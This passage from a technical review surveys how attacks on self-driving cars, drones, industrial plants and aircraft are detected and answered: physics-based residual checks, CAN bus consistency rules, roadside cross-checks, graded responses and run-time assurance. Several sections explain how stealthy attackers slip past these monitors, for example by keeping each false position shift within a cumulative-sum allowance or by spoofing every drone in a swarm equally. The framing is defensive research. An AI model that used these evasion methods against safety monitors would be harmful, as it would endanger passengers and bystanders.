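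SAVIOR, a later system for aerial and ground vehicles, predicts the readings of several sensors and keeps a cumulative sum for each. Its drone version checks data from the motion sensors, magnetometer and satellite receiver just before the controller uses it. Man and colleagues note that this approach requires a sophisticated physical model, which is one reason they trained a neural network instead.

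PID-Piper, which Dash, Li and colleagues presented in 2021, runs a second, learned controller that monitors the vehicle's main one and takes over during an attack. In tests on six robotic vehicles, three of them physical, it let the vehicle complete its mission in 83% of attacks. That percentage measures recovery, so it cannot be compared with PercepGuard's detection rates.

Most of this evidence comes from drones and small rovers, but the principle also applies to cars. When an intruder replaces a hard braking command with a gentle one, the car slows less than the physical model predicts. A monitor can detect this difference if it has the original command and a trustworthy measurement of the car's motion.

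A residual test would not catch the lane lines that Nguyen and colleagues projected onto the floor, because their robot followed its steering commands normally.

A large residual can also occur without an attack. Bulusu describes drones that became unstable after a change in payload because their software still assumed the old weight distribution. A car's response changes with its load, its tires and the road surface. If the model predicts that the brakes will slow the car at 6 meters per second squared but a wet road allows only 4, the residual is 2 without any attacker. The alarm would still be correct in one sense, because the car needs more room to stop.

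### Slow, small deviations

An attacker who knows the allowance can stay within it. In the position example, suppose each prediction starts from the previous reported position, and the attacker shifts the reported position another 10 centimeters sideways at every check. Each residual is then 10 centimeters, exactly the allowance, so the total stays at zero. After two seconds, the reported position is wrong by 2 meters, more than half the width of a typical lane. A car that steers to keep its reported position centered would be about 2 meters off center in the other direction.

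| Shift in reported position | Alarm | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 100 cm | First check | 100 cm |
| 20 cm at each check | Sixth check | 120 cm |
| 10 cm at each check | Never | 200 cm after two seconds, and growing |

These numbers ignore ordinary sensor noise, which would sometimes push the total up and force a careful attacker to go more slowly. But they show the basic problem, which is that the detector accepts each false position as the starting point for its next prediction. Bulusu notes that an attacker can also shape false data to look like the random noise the software expects.

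Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, designed stealthy attacks against monitors that compare a robotic vehicle's behavior with a model, and tested them on eight vehicles, three of them physical. The monitors did not detect the attacks, some of which took vehicles far off course or made them crash.

A cumulative sum still limits what an undetected attacker can do. If the total starts at zero and never passes the threshold, the residuals over n checks cannot add up to more than:

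τ + n × b

The attacker can use the whole allowance at every check and the 50-centimeter threshold once. In the example, that adds up to 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 centimeters over two seconds.

Reducing the allowance to 4 centimeters would lower the limit to 130 centimeters. But if ordinary residuals average 5 centimeters, the total would rise by about 1 centimeter per check even without an attack. The detector would then raise a false alarm roughly every five seconds.

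*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging detectors by comparing, at each setting, the fastest deviation an undetected attacker can cause with the average time between false alarms. This is more informative than a detection rate for a chosen set of attacks because it assumes that the attacker will adapt. The paper found that many published detectors did not limit the damage from stealthy attacks, although a suitable choice of detector and settings often could.

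A second source of evidence can lower the limit without more false alarms. Suppose the detector separately calculates the car's position from its wheel speeds and steering, without resetting to the reported position. With the same shift of 10 centimeters per check, the residuals grow to 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimeters. The total passes 50 on the fourth check, when the reported position is wrong by only 40 centimeters. But the calculated position gradually drifts, so the software has to correct it from time to time. If it uses the false position for the correction, the attacker gets another chance. A map matched to lidar data would be a safer reference.

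### Network messages and vehicle physics

A masquerade attack on a CAN bus can evade a monitor that checks only traffic patterns, but the contents of the false messages may still describe something a real car would not do.

*ATHENA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) detects such contradictions using rules learned from normal message traffic. For each message identifier, the system measures how the data change from one message to the next and sorts the changes into a few typical states. If state Y in one message was present every time state X occurred in another, and this happened often enough, the system adds the rule "X implies Y." It raises an alarm when a car's messages later break the rule. A separate set of rules covers message timing.

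Finding the rules takes a lot of computation, so a remote server does it and sends the rules to the car. Checking them takes little computation, and the researchers did it on a small onboard computer. The system does not need the manufacturer's description of what each message means.

The rules are learned from training data, so a rule that holds throughout that data may not reflect physics and can cause false alarms later. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that the brake pedal reaches its maximum whenever the accelerator pedal is released. A driver who lifts off the accelerator to coast would break this rule.

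The researchers tested ATHENA on ROAD, a public dataset of CAN traffic recorded from a real car. The table gives the results for the dataset's four masquerade attacks.

| False data | Attack samples detected | Alarms that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds | 95.6% | 99.96% | 91.7% |
| Speedometer | 92.3% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Coolant temperature | 82.5% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
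| Reverse light | 77.1% | 71.9% | 83.0% |

A neural network trained only on message timing caught 0.05% of the samples in the wheel-speed attack. The comparison suggests that message contents reveal much that timing does not. The attack sent a different false speed for each of the four wheels, which made the car roll to a stop. A car's wheels usually turn at similar speeds, so the false readings contradicted each other. An intruder who sent the same false speed for every wheel would remove that contradiction, although the speeds might still conflict with engine data.

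Some of the figures are inconsistent. If ATHENA detected 95.6% of the attack samples and 99.96% of its alarms were correct, it must have classified at least 95% of all samples correctly, but the listed accuracy is 91.7%. The listed F1 scores for all four attacks are also lower than the other figures imply. The figures may be averages calculated in different ways, but the paper does not explain this.

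Wang and colleagues report no false alarm rate or detection delay for these attacks and did not test against an adaptive attacker. In the coolant and reverse-light tests, more than a quarter of the alarms were false. Results on one dataset are also weak evidence about other cars. In Koltai and colleagues' tests, AssocRules, which also learns rules of this kind, did very well on some datasets but poorly on ROAD.

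All of ATHENA's evidence comes from the CAN bus. An intruder who controls one ECU is likely to create contradictions, because the other ECUs keep sending true data. An intruder who can impersonate several ECUs could keep the false messages consistent. Comparing the reported speed with the motion in the camera images would be a stronger check, if the images reach the monitor without passing over the CAN bus.

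### Roadside equipment and other cars

Evidence from outside the car has an advantage over all of these checks, because someone who has broken into the car does not automatically control that evidence. *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to use it.

A roadside unit could transmit the speed limit or the color of a traffic light, so a car would not have to rely on its camera to read an altered sign. If the unit had its own camera or lidar, it could share the objects it detected, which might reveal a hidden pedestrian or a false car. Nearby vehicles could help a car check its position. They could also compare raw satellite signals, because a spoofed signal may look different from the real one when receivers in several places record it.

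Liu and colleagues propose these checks but give no detection rates for them. The detector in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* worked in simulation, but the attacker also used the data that the cars shared to carry out the attack.

Liu and colleagues devote much of their article to such risks. A compromised roadside unit or car could falsely report a pedestrian about to step out from behind a bus and make other vehicles brake. A roadside sensor is also easier to attack than one on a car, because it stays in one place. If it sends its results to every passing car, one successful attack could affect many of them.

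Wireless messages can be late too. On a crowded channel, several seconds may pass between safety messages. A car moving at 30 meters a second travels 90 meters in three seconds, so the information could be too old to check its sensors against. The delay matters more for the positions of pedestrians than for speed limits, which change slowly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each car would still need to avoid collisions without outside help.

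### Detectors that join three or more layers

Most of the tested checks compare evidence from one or two layers. In 2015, Vuong and colleagues tested detectors that combined network, processor and physical signals, but the robot they used had no learned driving model.

In their 2026 chapter, Tsai and colleagues propose a much broader design, which adds a cross-layer coordinator that monitors alarms from every part of the vehicle, checks that the layers are consistent and reconfigures the system when they are not. For example, it could switch to a backup module or a different type of sensor. Timing measurements and memory errors could also be useful evidence for such a coordinator.

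The researchers tested only their two separate detectors on the small QCar, not the coordinator. In one part of the data, the detector for camera blinding flagged 4% of normal samples and missed no attacks, but the researchers chose the detection threshold after seeing the results it produced. Their main test is therefore a better guide. It covered all the data, and the reported figures imply that the detector flagged about 22% of normal samples and missed about 11% of attacks.

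| Design | Evidence compared | Test | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Label, movement and the car's speed | Recorded and simulated driving, dashcam video | Yes |
| PhySense | Label, size, texture, behavior and interactions | Recorded and simulated driving, Tesla recordings | Yes |
| Control invariants | Command and physical response | Drones and small ground vehicles | Yes, in later work that evaded similar monitors |
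| ATHENA | Messages from different ECUs | Recorded CAN traffic | No |
| Roadside cross-checks | The car's perception and outside sensors | Proposed | – |
| Cross-layer coordinator | Alarms and data from every layer | Proposed, with two detectors tested separately | – |

None of the cross-layer detectors described here ran live on a full-size self-driving car. The recordings from real cars show that some of the evidence also appears outside a simulator, but the detectors did not have to share the car's computer with its driving software or interrupt a maneuver. A test of the coordinator would have to include both conditions, along with attacks on more than one layer. It should also include attacks on the coordinator itself, which Tsai and colleagues list as a possible target because a false decision there could affect the whole vehicle.

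## What limits a detector that spans layers, and what should follow an alarm?

Attacks are rare, so nearly all the data reaching a cross-layer coordinator would come from ordinary driving. Most of its alarms would therefore probably be false, but the car would still have to respond to them while moving.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives 60,000 hours a day and its detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The operator receives 60 false alarms a day. If someone attacks one vehicle a month and the detector never misses, the operator will receive about 1,800 false alarms for each real one.

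One false alarm per 1,000 hours is already a demanding target. A detector that decides ten times a second makes 36 million decisions in that time, and only one can be a false alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate per decision, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour.

Test results can hide this problem when attacks make up much of the data. In the camera-blinding test by Tsai and colleagues, about half the samples came from attacks, and most alarms were correct. If one sample in a million came from an attack, about one in 240,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

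### Combining two checks

One remedy is to require two checks to agree. Suppose each check detects 90% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Both checks then detect 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks, and both raise a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of decisions made when there is no attack. The table applies these rates to a million decisions, ten of them during attacks.

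| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks detected, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% | 8.1 | 100 |
| Either is enough | 99% | 1.99% | 9.9 | 19,900 |

Requiring agreement removes 99% of false alarms but misses about one more attack in ten. Only about one in 13 of the remaining alarms is real.

These figures assume that the checks raise false alarms independently, but rain can easily make their false alarms coincide. Suppose heavy rain falls 5% of the time and raises each check's false alarm rate to 10%, while the rate in dry weather is about 0.53%. Each check's rate still averages 1%, but both checks raise false alarms together about 0.053% of the time, five times the rate in the table. About 95% of these joint alarms occur in the rain, so a storm could trigger them in many cars in one city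 at once.

Glare has a similar effect if both checks use the camera. A detector cannot treat such conditions as exceptional. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), give heavy rain and low sun as examples of critical conditions.

A shared clock can also make two checks fail together. One check might compare the camera with the lidar while the other compares the car's position with a map, but both need to know when each sensor took its measurement. If the clock jumps by a tenth of a second between measurements, a car traveling at 30 meters a second will appear 3 meters out of place. Both checks may then raise an alarm even though every sensor is working.

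In the extreme case, where the two checks always make the same mistakes, requiring both to raise an alarm leaves the false alarm rate at 1%, and accepting an alarm from either leaves the detection rate at 90%. Developers can measure how often false alarms coincide by recording normal driving in many conditions, but they can't learn from those recordings how often both checks would miss an attack, especially one designed to evade both.

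### Where the monitor runs

A monitor can also fail because the attacker controls the computer it runs on. In Tsai and colleagues' tampering test, the ECU whose files the attack changed also calculated the hash. A protected location held the correct hash, so changing the model did not change the reference. But an intruder with full control of the ECU could alter the program that compares the two hashes so that it always reports a match.

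Detection speed also depends on when files are checked. The researchers used update intervals of one, three and five seconds, so a file changed just after a check might stay in use for almost the whole interval. The 0.03-second detection time came from an attack that began at exactly 25 seconds, possibly just before a scheduled check. For a full-size car with dozens of software modules, they suggest checking only safety-critical files, on a staggered schedule or when a program restarts, which saves computation but could leave longer gaps between checks.

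A separate processor can keep working after an intruder takes over the driving computer. But if the processor gets all its data from the same CAN bus, an intruder on the bus can send it false speed and braking reports. A motion sensor wired directly to the processor would show whether the car was really slowing down.

| Arrangement | What it can withstand | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
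| Monitor on the driving computer | Attacks that stay outside that computer | An intruder who controls the computer |
| Separate processor, fed by the shared bus | A compromised driving computer | False messages on the bus |
| Separate processor with its own sensors | A compromised computer or bus | Deception of those sensors, or a failure of shared power |
| Protected log | Later attempts to erase the evidence | Data that were false when the log recorded them |

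A protected log lets investigators reconstruct an attack afterward, but it does not stop one. It works best with one of the other arrangements, because a log of false speed messages looks like a log of true ones.

The monitor also needs a reliable way to act on an alarm. If its brake request travels over a bus that the intruder controls, the intruder may be able to block or replace the request. In that case, even a monitor with a separate processor and excellent sensors would detect the attack without being able to stop the car.

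### Choosing a response

Ignoring the suspect source is the least disruptive response, but it requires identifying which source is wrong. If the lidar data show an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, discarding the lidar data could be correct or hide a real obstacle. A third source can sometimes show which of the two is wrong. Ignoring a camera may also leave the car unable to read traffic lights.

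Slowing down helps whichever source is wrong. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, and the car can speed up again if the alarm turns out to be false. But a slow car is a hazard in fast traffic, and slowing may be impossible if the intruder controls the brakes.

Handing control to a person works only if someone is ready to drive. Under the EU rules, a remote operator can request a stop or confirm a maneuver that a driverless vehicle proposes while stationary, but may not drive the vehicle. Vehicles that also have a manual mode can switch to it only at a standstill, so a passenger could not take the wheel to avoid a crash.

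Other automated cars rely on a person as a backup. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vehicle security company's summary of new UN rules, explains that such a car must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

A car cannot stop instantly after an alarm, even if stopping seems safest. The EU rules call a safe stop a minimal risk maneuver, in which the car should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared, though they allow harder braking after a severe failure. At 4 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 30 meters per second takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 meters to stop. It has to steer and avoid other vehicles throughout, possibly with the sensor or computer that triggered the alarm.

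A fallback controller or backup program can let a vehicle keep driving after an alarm. When Tsai and colleagues' QCar detected altered files, it switched to a backup perception program and restored the trusted files, which took 0.002 seconds in one run. In another run, the tampering began at 10 seconds, and the vehicle still stopped at a stop sign at 20 seconds. It was moving at only about 0.33 meters a second, so the test provides little evidence about switching programs at road speed.

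That backup worked because the fault was in the software it replaced. A backup for a blinded camera would need another sensor, or a way to park without the camera.

### Stopping vehicles with false alarms

If every alarm makes a car stop, an attacker who wants to block a road only has to trigger the alarm. This may be easier than fooling the driving software. For example, sensor fusion might reject a crude false object in the lidar data, but a consistency check might still raise an alarm because the lidar and camera data didn't match. A more sensitive check would catch more attacks but would also be easier to exploit.

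Vehicles could stay stopped after the original disturbance ends, because the EU rules let a stopped vehicle move again only after its self-checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. If an operator needs ten minutes for each stop, 60 false alarms a day would take ten hours of work. If 500 cars stopped within an hour, clearing them would take about 83 hours.

One way to limit this danger is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. In the two-check example, the car could save data and leave a larger gap ahead when either check raises an alarm, but stop only when both do. It would then stop for only 81% of attacks but take some precaution against 99%.

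EU law already tolerates one kind of brief anomaly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If a temporary positioning error makes such a car appear to leave its permitted area, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. This prevents needless stops, but a brief false satellite signal could look like the same kind of error.

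### A graded response tested in simulation

In January 2026, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, described a system called RAIL that adjusts its response to the level of risk. It calculates three warning values between 0 and 1. The steering value rises when the car follows a different curve from the one it planned, and the collision value rises as the time to a possible collision shrinks. The lidar value measures how unusual the sensor's readings are. With the weights used in the tests, RAIL combines them as follows:

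risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × lidar)

If all three values are 0.5, the risk is 0.42, which is above the threshold of 0.3. If the steering value is 1 and the others are 0, the risk is exactly 0.3, so strong evidence of tampered steering needs at least slight support from another value to exceed the threshold. With these settings, only the collision value can exceed the threshold alone, although the paper describes the formula as letting one strong warning raise the risk enough.

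Above the threshold, RAIL chooses a correction, such as restricting the steering, braking or limiting the speed. It then blends the correction with the driving model's command:

final command = (1 − α) × model's command + α × corrected command

The correction's share, α, increases with the risk. RAIL learns which correction to choose partly from whether a person soon had to take over, and a person can override it at any time.

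The researchers tested RAIL in simulation with bursts of false commands and false lidar obstacles. They compared it with PPO, a standard way to train a model by trial and error, and with HACO and HAIM, which also learn from human guidance. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Attack and system | Reached the destination safely | Human took over | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
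| False commands, PPO | 23% | 85% | 62% |
| False commands, HACO | 58% | 90% | 75% |
| False commands, HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands, RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False obstacle, PPO | 49% | 21% | 23% |
| False obstacle, HACO | 74% | 24% | 29% |
| False obstacle, HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| False obstacle, RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

Without an attack, RAIL reached the destination safely in 85% of runs. Its clearest advantage was needing fewer human takeovers. The other columns are harder to interpret because some of their figures conflict. A successful attack ends in a collision or a departure from the road, so no run should count as both a safe arrival and a successful attack. Yet for HACO under false commands, the two percentages add up to 133%, possibly because they come from different sets of runs.

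The false commands also entered after the driving model but before RAIL's safety layer, so RAIL always set the final command. An intruder on a real CAN bus could change the command after the safety layer had corrected it. RAIL might still detect that the car was following the wrong curve, but its next correction would have to cross the same bus.

The definition of a successful attack leaves out needless braking. A false obstacle that made the car stop safely in the middle of the road would count as a failed attack, even if stopping the car was the attacker's goal. The false obstacle also fed into RAIL's collision value, so RAIL itself could have helped cause such a stop. Wasif and colleagues give no false alarm rate and did not test an adaptive attacker.

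The researchers did measure the effects of too much caution. RAIL's training penalizes unnecessary corrections. Removing this penalty cut the average speed from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the share of safe arrivals from 85% to 74%, while safety violations fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72 per run. The researchers plan hardware-in-the-loop tests, which could show whether RAIL can react in time on a real onboard computer.

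### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Countries that apply the regulation use it when they approve new vehicle types. It requires manufacturers to detect and respond to attacks, log data that help with detection, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. Manufacturers must report the results at least once a year and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe".

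The regulation requires vehicles to have measures that detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigations. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, and it doesn't specify what a moving car should do after an alarm.

It requires manufacturers to use measures to detect and recover from denial-of-service attacks, but for malicious internal messages, such as false commands on a CAN bus, detection measures only "should be considered".

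Regulation 155 does not require cross-layer detection. The closest it comes is an optional measure, which suggests that manufacturers could counter manipulated sensor or transmitted data by "correlating the data from different sources of information". Comparing two sensors in the same layer would satisfy it. Manufacturers must consider how a vehicle's parts interact when they assess its risks, but they do this on paper rather than while the car drives.

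National authorities decide what performance is good enough and share their criteria with each other. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), for example, sets out Italy's methods.

ISO/SAE 21434 is an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. Regulation 155 doesn't require manufacturers to follow it and mentions it only as an example of what assessors should know. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, recommends using the standard to build a management system that covers monitoring and incident response. Such a system organizes the manufacturer's work, but engineers still have to decide which signals each car compares.

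The EU rules for driverless vehicles go further by requiring the car to detect malfunctions and perform a minimal risk maneuver if it can no longer drive. A malfunction means a failure or unintended behavior relative to the system's design. A hacked ECU probably qualifies, but a camera that accurately records a false lane line is working as designed. The rules treat false detections separately, as a matter of operational safety.

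The EU rules refer to Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. They require the car to record failures, emergency maneuvers and minimal risk maneuvers, but do not list security alarms. If an alarm made the car stop, the car would record the stop and, where appropriate, the reason. It might not record an alarm that only made it slow down.

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organizations object within six months of July 30, 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

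The new rules depend more on manufacturers' safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN discussions. AUTOCRYPT describes the rules' approach to cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance under which incident reports would cover any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant ECU, not only actual compromises. The draft would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. The broader wording may cover most such manipulation, but it is less clear whether it would cover false commands sent between two ECUs that were working correctly.

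## What do the vehicle results imply for monitoring other learned controllers?

Cross-layer detection works in a vehicle when four conditions hold. The monitor must have an independent measurement of what happened, which an attacker who corrupts the controller cannot change. The vehicle's dynamics must be known, so that the monitor can calculate what a command should do. The vehicle must have a safe fallback, such as slowing down. And the monitor must have time to act before the harm is done.

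Cars don't always meet these conditions. A wet road changes the dynamics, and a stopped car can be a hazard. Other machines meet some of the conditions better than cars do and some much worse, so a result from cars supports only an inference about a drone or a power plant until someone tests it there.

### Drones and ground robots

Drones and ground robots are the systems most similar to self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues describe one architecture for all three, in which perception and localization feed planning and control. But drones need much faster control. The open-source autopilot PX4 runs its lowest-level control loop 400 times a second, using motion sensors to keep the drone stable. If those sensors give false readings, the drone can crash within seconds.

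Extra motion sensors of the same type may not help, because a sound or radio signal that disturbs one can disturb them all. In *MARS*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) added sensors that count each propeller's turns, which these signals do not affect. The propeller speeds show how hard the rotors are pushing and twisting the drone. The detector combines them with the drone's position and heading to estimate its tilt and rotation without using the motion sensors. It then compares this estimate with the motion sensors' readings and keeps a cumulative sum of the difference.

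The independent estimate made detection faster and raised the detection rate. In simulation, a cumulative-sum detector using the usual estimate, which includes the suspect motion data, took an average of 0.634 seconds to detect one type of sound attack. MARS, which uses the independent estimate, took 0.024 seconds. At a 1% false alarm rate, MARS had a detection rate of 99.8% for this attack, compared with 93.7% for the other detector.

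In real flights, MARS detected four types of attack in an average of 0.024 to 0.065 seconds. If the drone was following a route, it then braked, hovered until the attack ended, and continued. In simulation, the drone also resumed its mission during the attack, without using its motion sensors. Three earlier recovery methods kept a simulated hovering drone in the air for an average of one to three seconds, while the drone with MARS survived every attack. Recovery made a simulated 10-meter tracking mission take 28 to 29 seconds instead of 23.

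These flights did not test every part of a real attack. The researchers inserted the false readings through the autopilot's software, and a camera system replaced satellite positioning indoors. The estimate also becomes less accurate in fast maneuvers, so the drone has to brake first. MARS relies on the position data being correct, so an attacker who also falsified that data could cause errors in the recovery.

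Other evidence can come from the drone's battery and computer. *I will always be by your side* (Asif, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a system that uses these signals to detect attacks that bypass the sensors. A university news release, FIU News' *SHIELD Activated* (2025), reports that in hardware-in-the-loop tests, detection took an average of 0.21 seconds and recovery 0.36 seconds. SHIELD learns a signature for each kind of attack, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones, as the detectors on the Greenwich robots did.

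Drones in a swarm can also check their reported positions against the distances between them. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes an attack that this check misses, in which false satellite signals shift every drone's reported position equally, so the distances still match. When the shift grew by one centimeter a second, the positions were wrong by 3.6 meters after 400 seconds.

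Giving some of the drones a trusted outside position reference kept the error near half a meter, even for drones without one. But when the references all drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple detector caught only 12% of attacks. Correcting for the drift with data from a period without an attack raised the detection rate to 97%.

### When a drone cannot simply stop

A car can usually brake to a stop, but a drone has to keep flying or find somewhere to land. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) points out that an emergency landing could put a drone in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. The landing may even be the attacker's goal. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) cites Iran's claim that it used a cyberattack to make a US surveillance drone land on its territory.

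A controller recovering from an attack also needs to keep the vehicle within its mission's limits, not just avoid a crash. In one of Dash and colleagues' tests, an earlier recovery method kept a drone in the air but let it drop to 15 meters, although its mission required at least 25. SpecGuard is a learned controller trained to respect such limits while recovering. It recovered drones and rovers from 92% of attacks and kept them within their limits in 87.5% of cases. On real vehicles, it recovered from more than 90%. Each attack affected only one sensor, and these figures measure recovery, not detection.

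*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose safe commands without deciding which sensor is false. The method computes every position and speed consistent with the data, assuming that no more than a set number of sensors are giving false readings, then chooses a command that is safe for all of those possibilities. If one sensor put a drone 1 meter from a boundary and another put it 5 meters away, the drone would fly as if the boundary were 1 meter away. If no command is safe for every possibility, the drone tries to hover in place. The researchers tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone, but acknowledge that under some attacks no command can guarantee safety.

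Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that existing recovery methods need someone to choose safe destinations before the flight. They propose that a language model choose a landing place from the drone's camera images, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one, while a separate program verifies the choice. They have not yet tested this proposal. If the attacker had also manipulated the camera's input, the model could choose the wrong roof.

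A learned flight controller can also resist some false data without an alarm. In *ARMOR* (2025), such a controller completed 87% of missions with false satellite data and 83% with false gyroscope data, and never crashed. One comparison controller crashed in 50% and 60% of these tests, respectively. ARMOR also did better than the others when the false data changed gradually. Residual detectors on drones can miss such changes for a long time, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025).

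Fast detection with an independent sensor and recovery in the air have therefore both been demonstrated for drones. MARS protected a conventional controller, but we can fairly safely infer that it would also work with a learned one, because its check compares sensors and does not depend on how the controller works. There is less evidence for ground robots, but a fallback is easier to design for them because they can usually stop.

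### Industrial plants and power grids

Engineers have long used physical models to monitor industrial plants, and the physics can be simple. If 10 liters of water a second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 240 liters a minute. If the level sensor shows no change, its reading conflicts with the flow sensors' readings. A large tank fills slowly, so a monitor may have minutes to react instead of a fraction of a second.

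Many researchers test detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for security research. *SRLR* (2025) describes a dataset from 51 of its sensors and actuators, covering seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12% of the test samples come from attacks, far more than a real plant would normally experience.

Scores also depend on how researchers count detections. In a test on a system that controls a power grid's frequency, *SRLR* reports an F1 score for one detector of 0.72 under one scoring method and 0.99 under another. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a control room.

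*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared three test settings: network data from a large working facility, a water treatment testbed and a simulated power grid (NIST, 2016). Real plant data show how often ordinary operation would cause an alarm, while a testbed lets researchers carry out attacks that would be too dangerous in a working plant.

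A perfectly covert attack requires complete knowledge of the plant, which is hard to get. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested two detectors against a covert attack on a simulated plant, with measurement noise and some mismatch between the model and the plant. Both detected the attack, but the cumulative-sum detector took much longer and barely passed its alarm threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds just above the highest values in runs without an attack, which guaranteed that neither detector would raise a false alarm in those runs.

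Plants also have layers that a monitor can compare. Small industrial computers control the pumps and valves, while a separate database records what operators see. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test scenarios in which the operators' records look normal but the values at the control level do not. A detector that used only the operators' database would find nothing unusual. The researchers built these scenarios by inserting recorded SWaT attack data into normal data, so the content is realistic, but the scenarios did not happen in a running plant.

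Power grids show the risk of relying on residuals. Grid operators estimate the state of the whole network from many meters, then check how well the readings fit that estimate. A faulty meter usually leaves a large residual. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that some combinations of false measurements make the estimate wrong without changing the residual. The false readings are consistent with one another and with the grid model, much as the swarm's false positions are consistent with the distances between drones.

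Lowering the alarm threshold cannot solve this problem, because the attack does not change the number being tested. Researchers worked out which meters operators most need to protect so that an attacker cannot falsify a complete and consistent set. They also proposed adding secure, precisely timed measuring devices at selected points in the grid, which, like protecting the meters, restores an independent measurement.

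Physics-based detection has been demonstrated for plants and grids, but mostly with conventional controllers, so its value for a plant run by a learned controller is an inference. Bulusu identifies learned control without stability guarantees as a research gap in several industries, including this one. A residual could show that a valve had not followed its command, but not whether the command was sensible. Fallback can also be harder than for a car, since disconnecting part of a grid may cut power to hospitals and homes.

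### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers use run-time assurance to limit controllers they cannot fully verify. A simple monitor watches the main controller and overrides it before the aircraft enters a dangerous state. One common design, called Simplex, pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the simpler controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, not do everything the complex one can.

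The monitor has to intervene early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 meters, is descending at 50 meters a second, and needs four seconds to level out. If the descent slows steadily, the aircraft loses 100 meters while leveling out, so the monitor has to act at 400 meters or higher. Some monitors calculate all the states the aircraft could reach in the next few seconds and switch controllers if any is unsafe.

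*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of run-time assurance on an F-16 fighter jet. The system, called Guardrails, changes the operator's commands as little as possible by blending them with safe ones. It enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and the area in which the jet could fly. According to the paper, the operator could be a human or an AI system, but a human pilot flew these tests, so it is an inference that Guardrails would also work with a learned controller on the jet.

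Engineers may not know an aircraft's dynamics exactly, especially during test flights, which are often flown to measure them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses many simulated flights to calibrate warnings statistically, so that a pilot has time to abandon a maneuver. This method requires less exact knowledge of the dynamics, but its warnings may become unreliable if the real aircraft behaves differently from all the simulated ones.

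Run-time assurance has an advantage over attack detection because it works without identifying why a command is dangerous. An intruder, a flipped bit and a badly trained model can all produce the same steep descent, and the monitor would correct it in each case. But the monitor must act after the last point where someone could change the command. It also does not stop harmful commands that stay within the safety limits, such as flying to the wrong airport.

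The monitor still depends on an accurate measurement of the aircraft's position. If an attacker makes a descending aircraft's altitude reading 200 meters too high, the monitor in the example above will not act until the aircraft's true altitude is 200 meters, which is already below its limit. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of radio networks, finds that earlier safety guarantees allow for random errors in the monitor's measurements but not for deliberate ones. Engineers can estimate how often random errors will cause a failure, but those estimates don't cover an attacker who chooses an error that makes the monitor fail when it is needed.

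### Robots run by vision-language-action models

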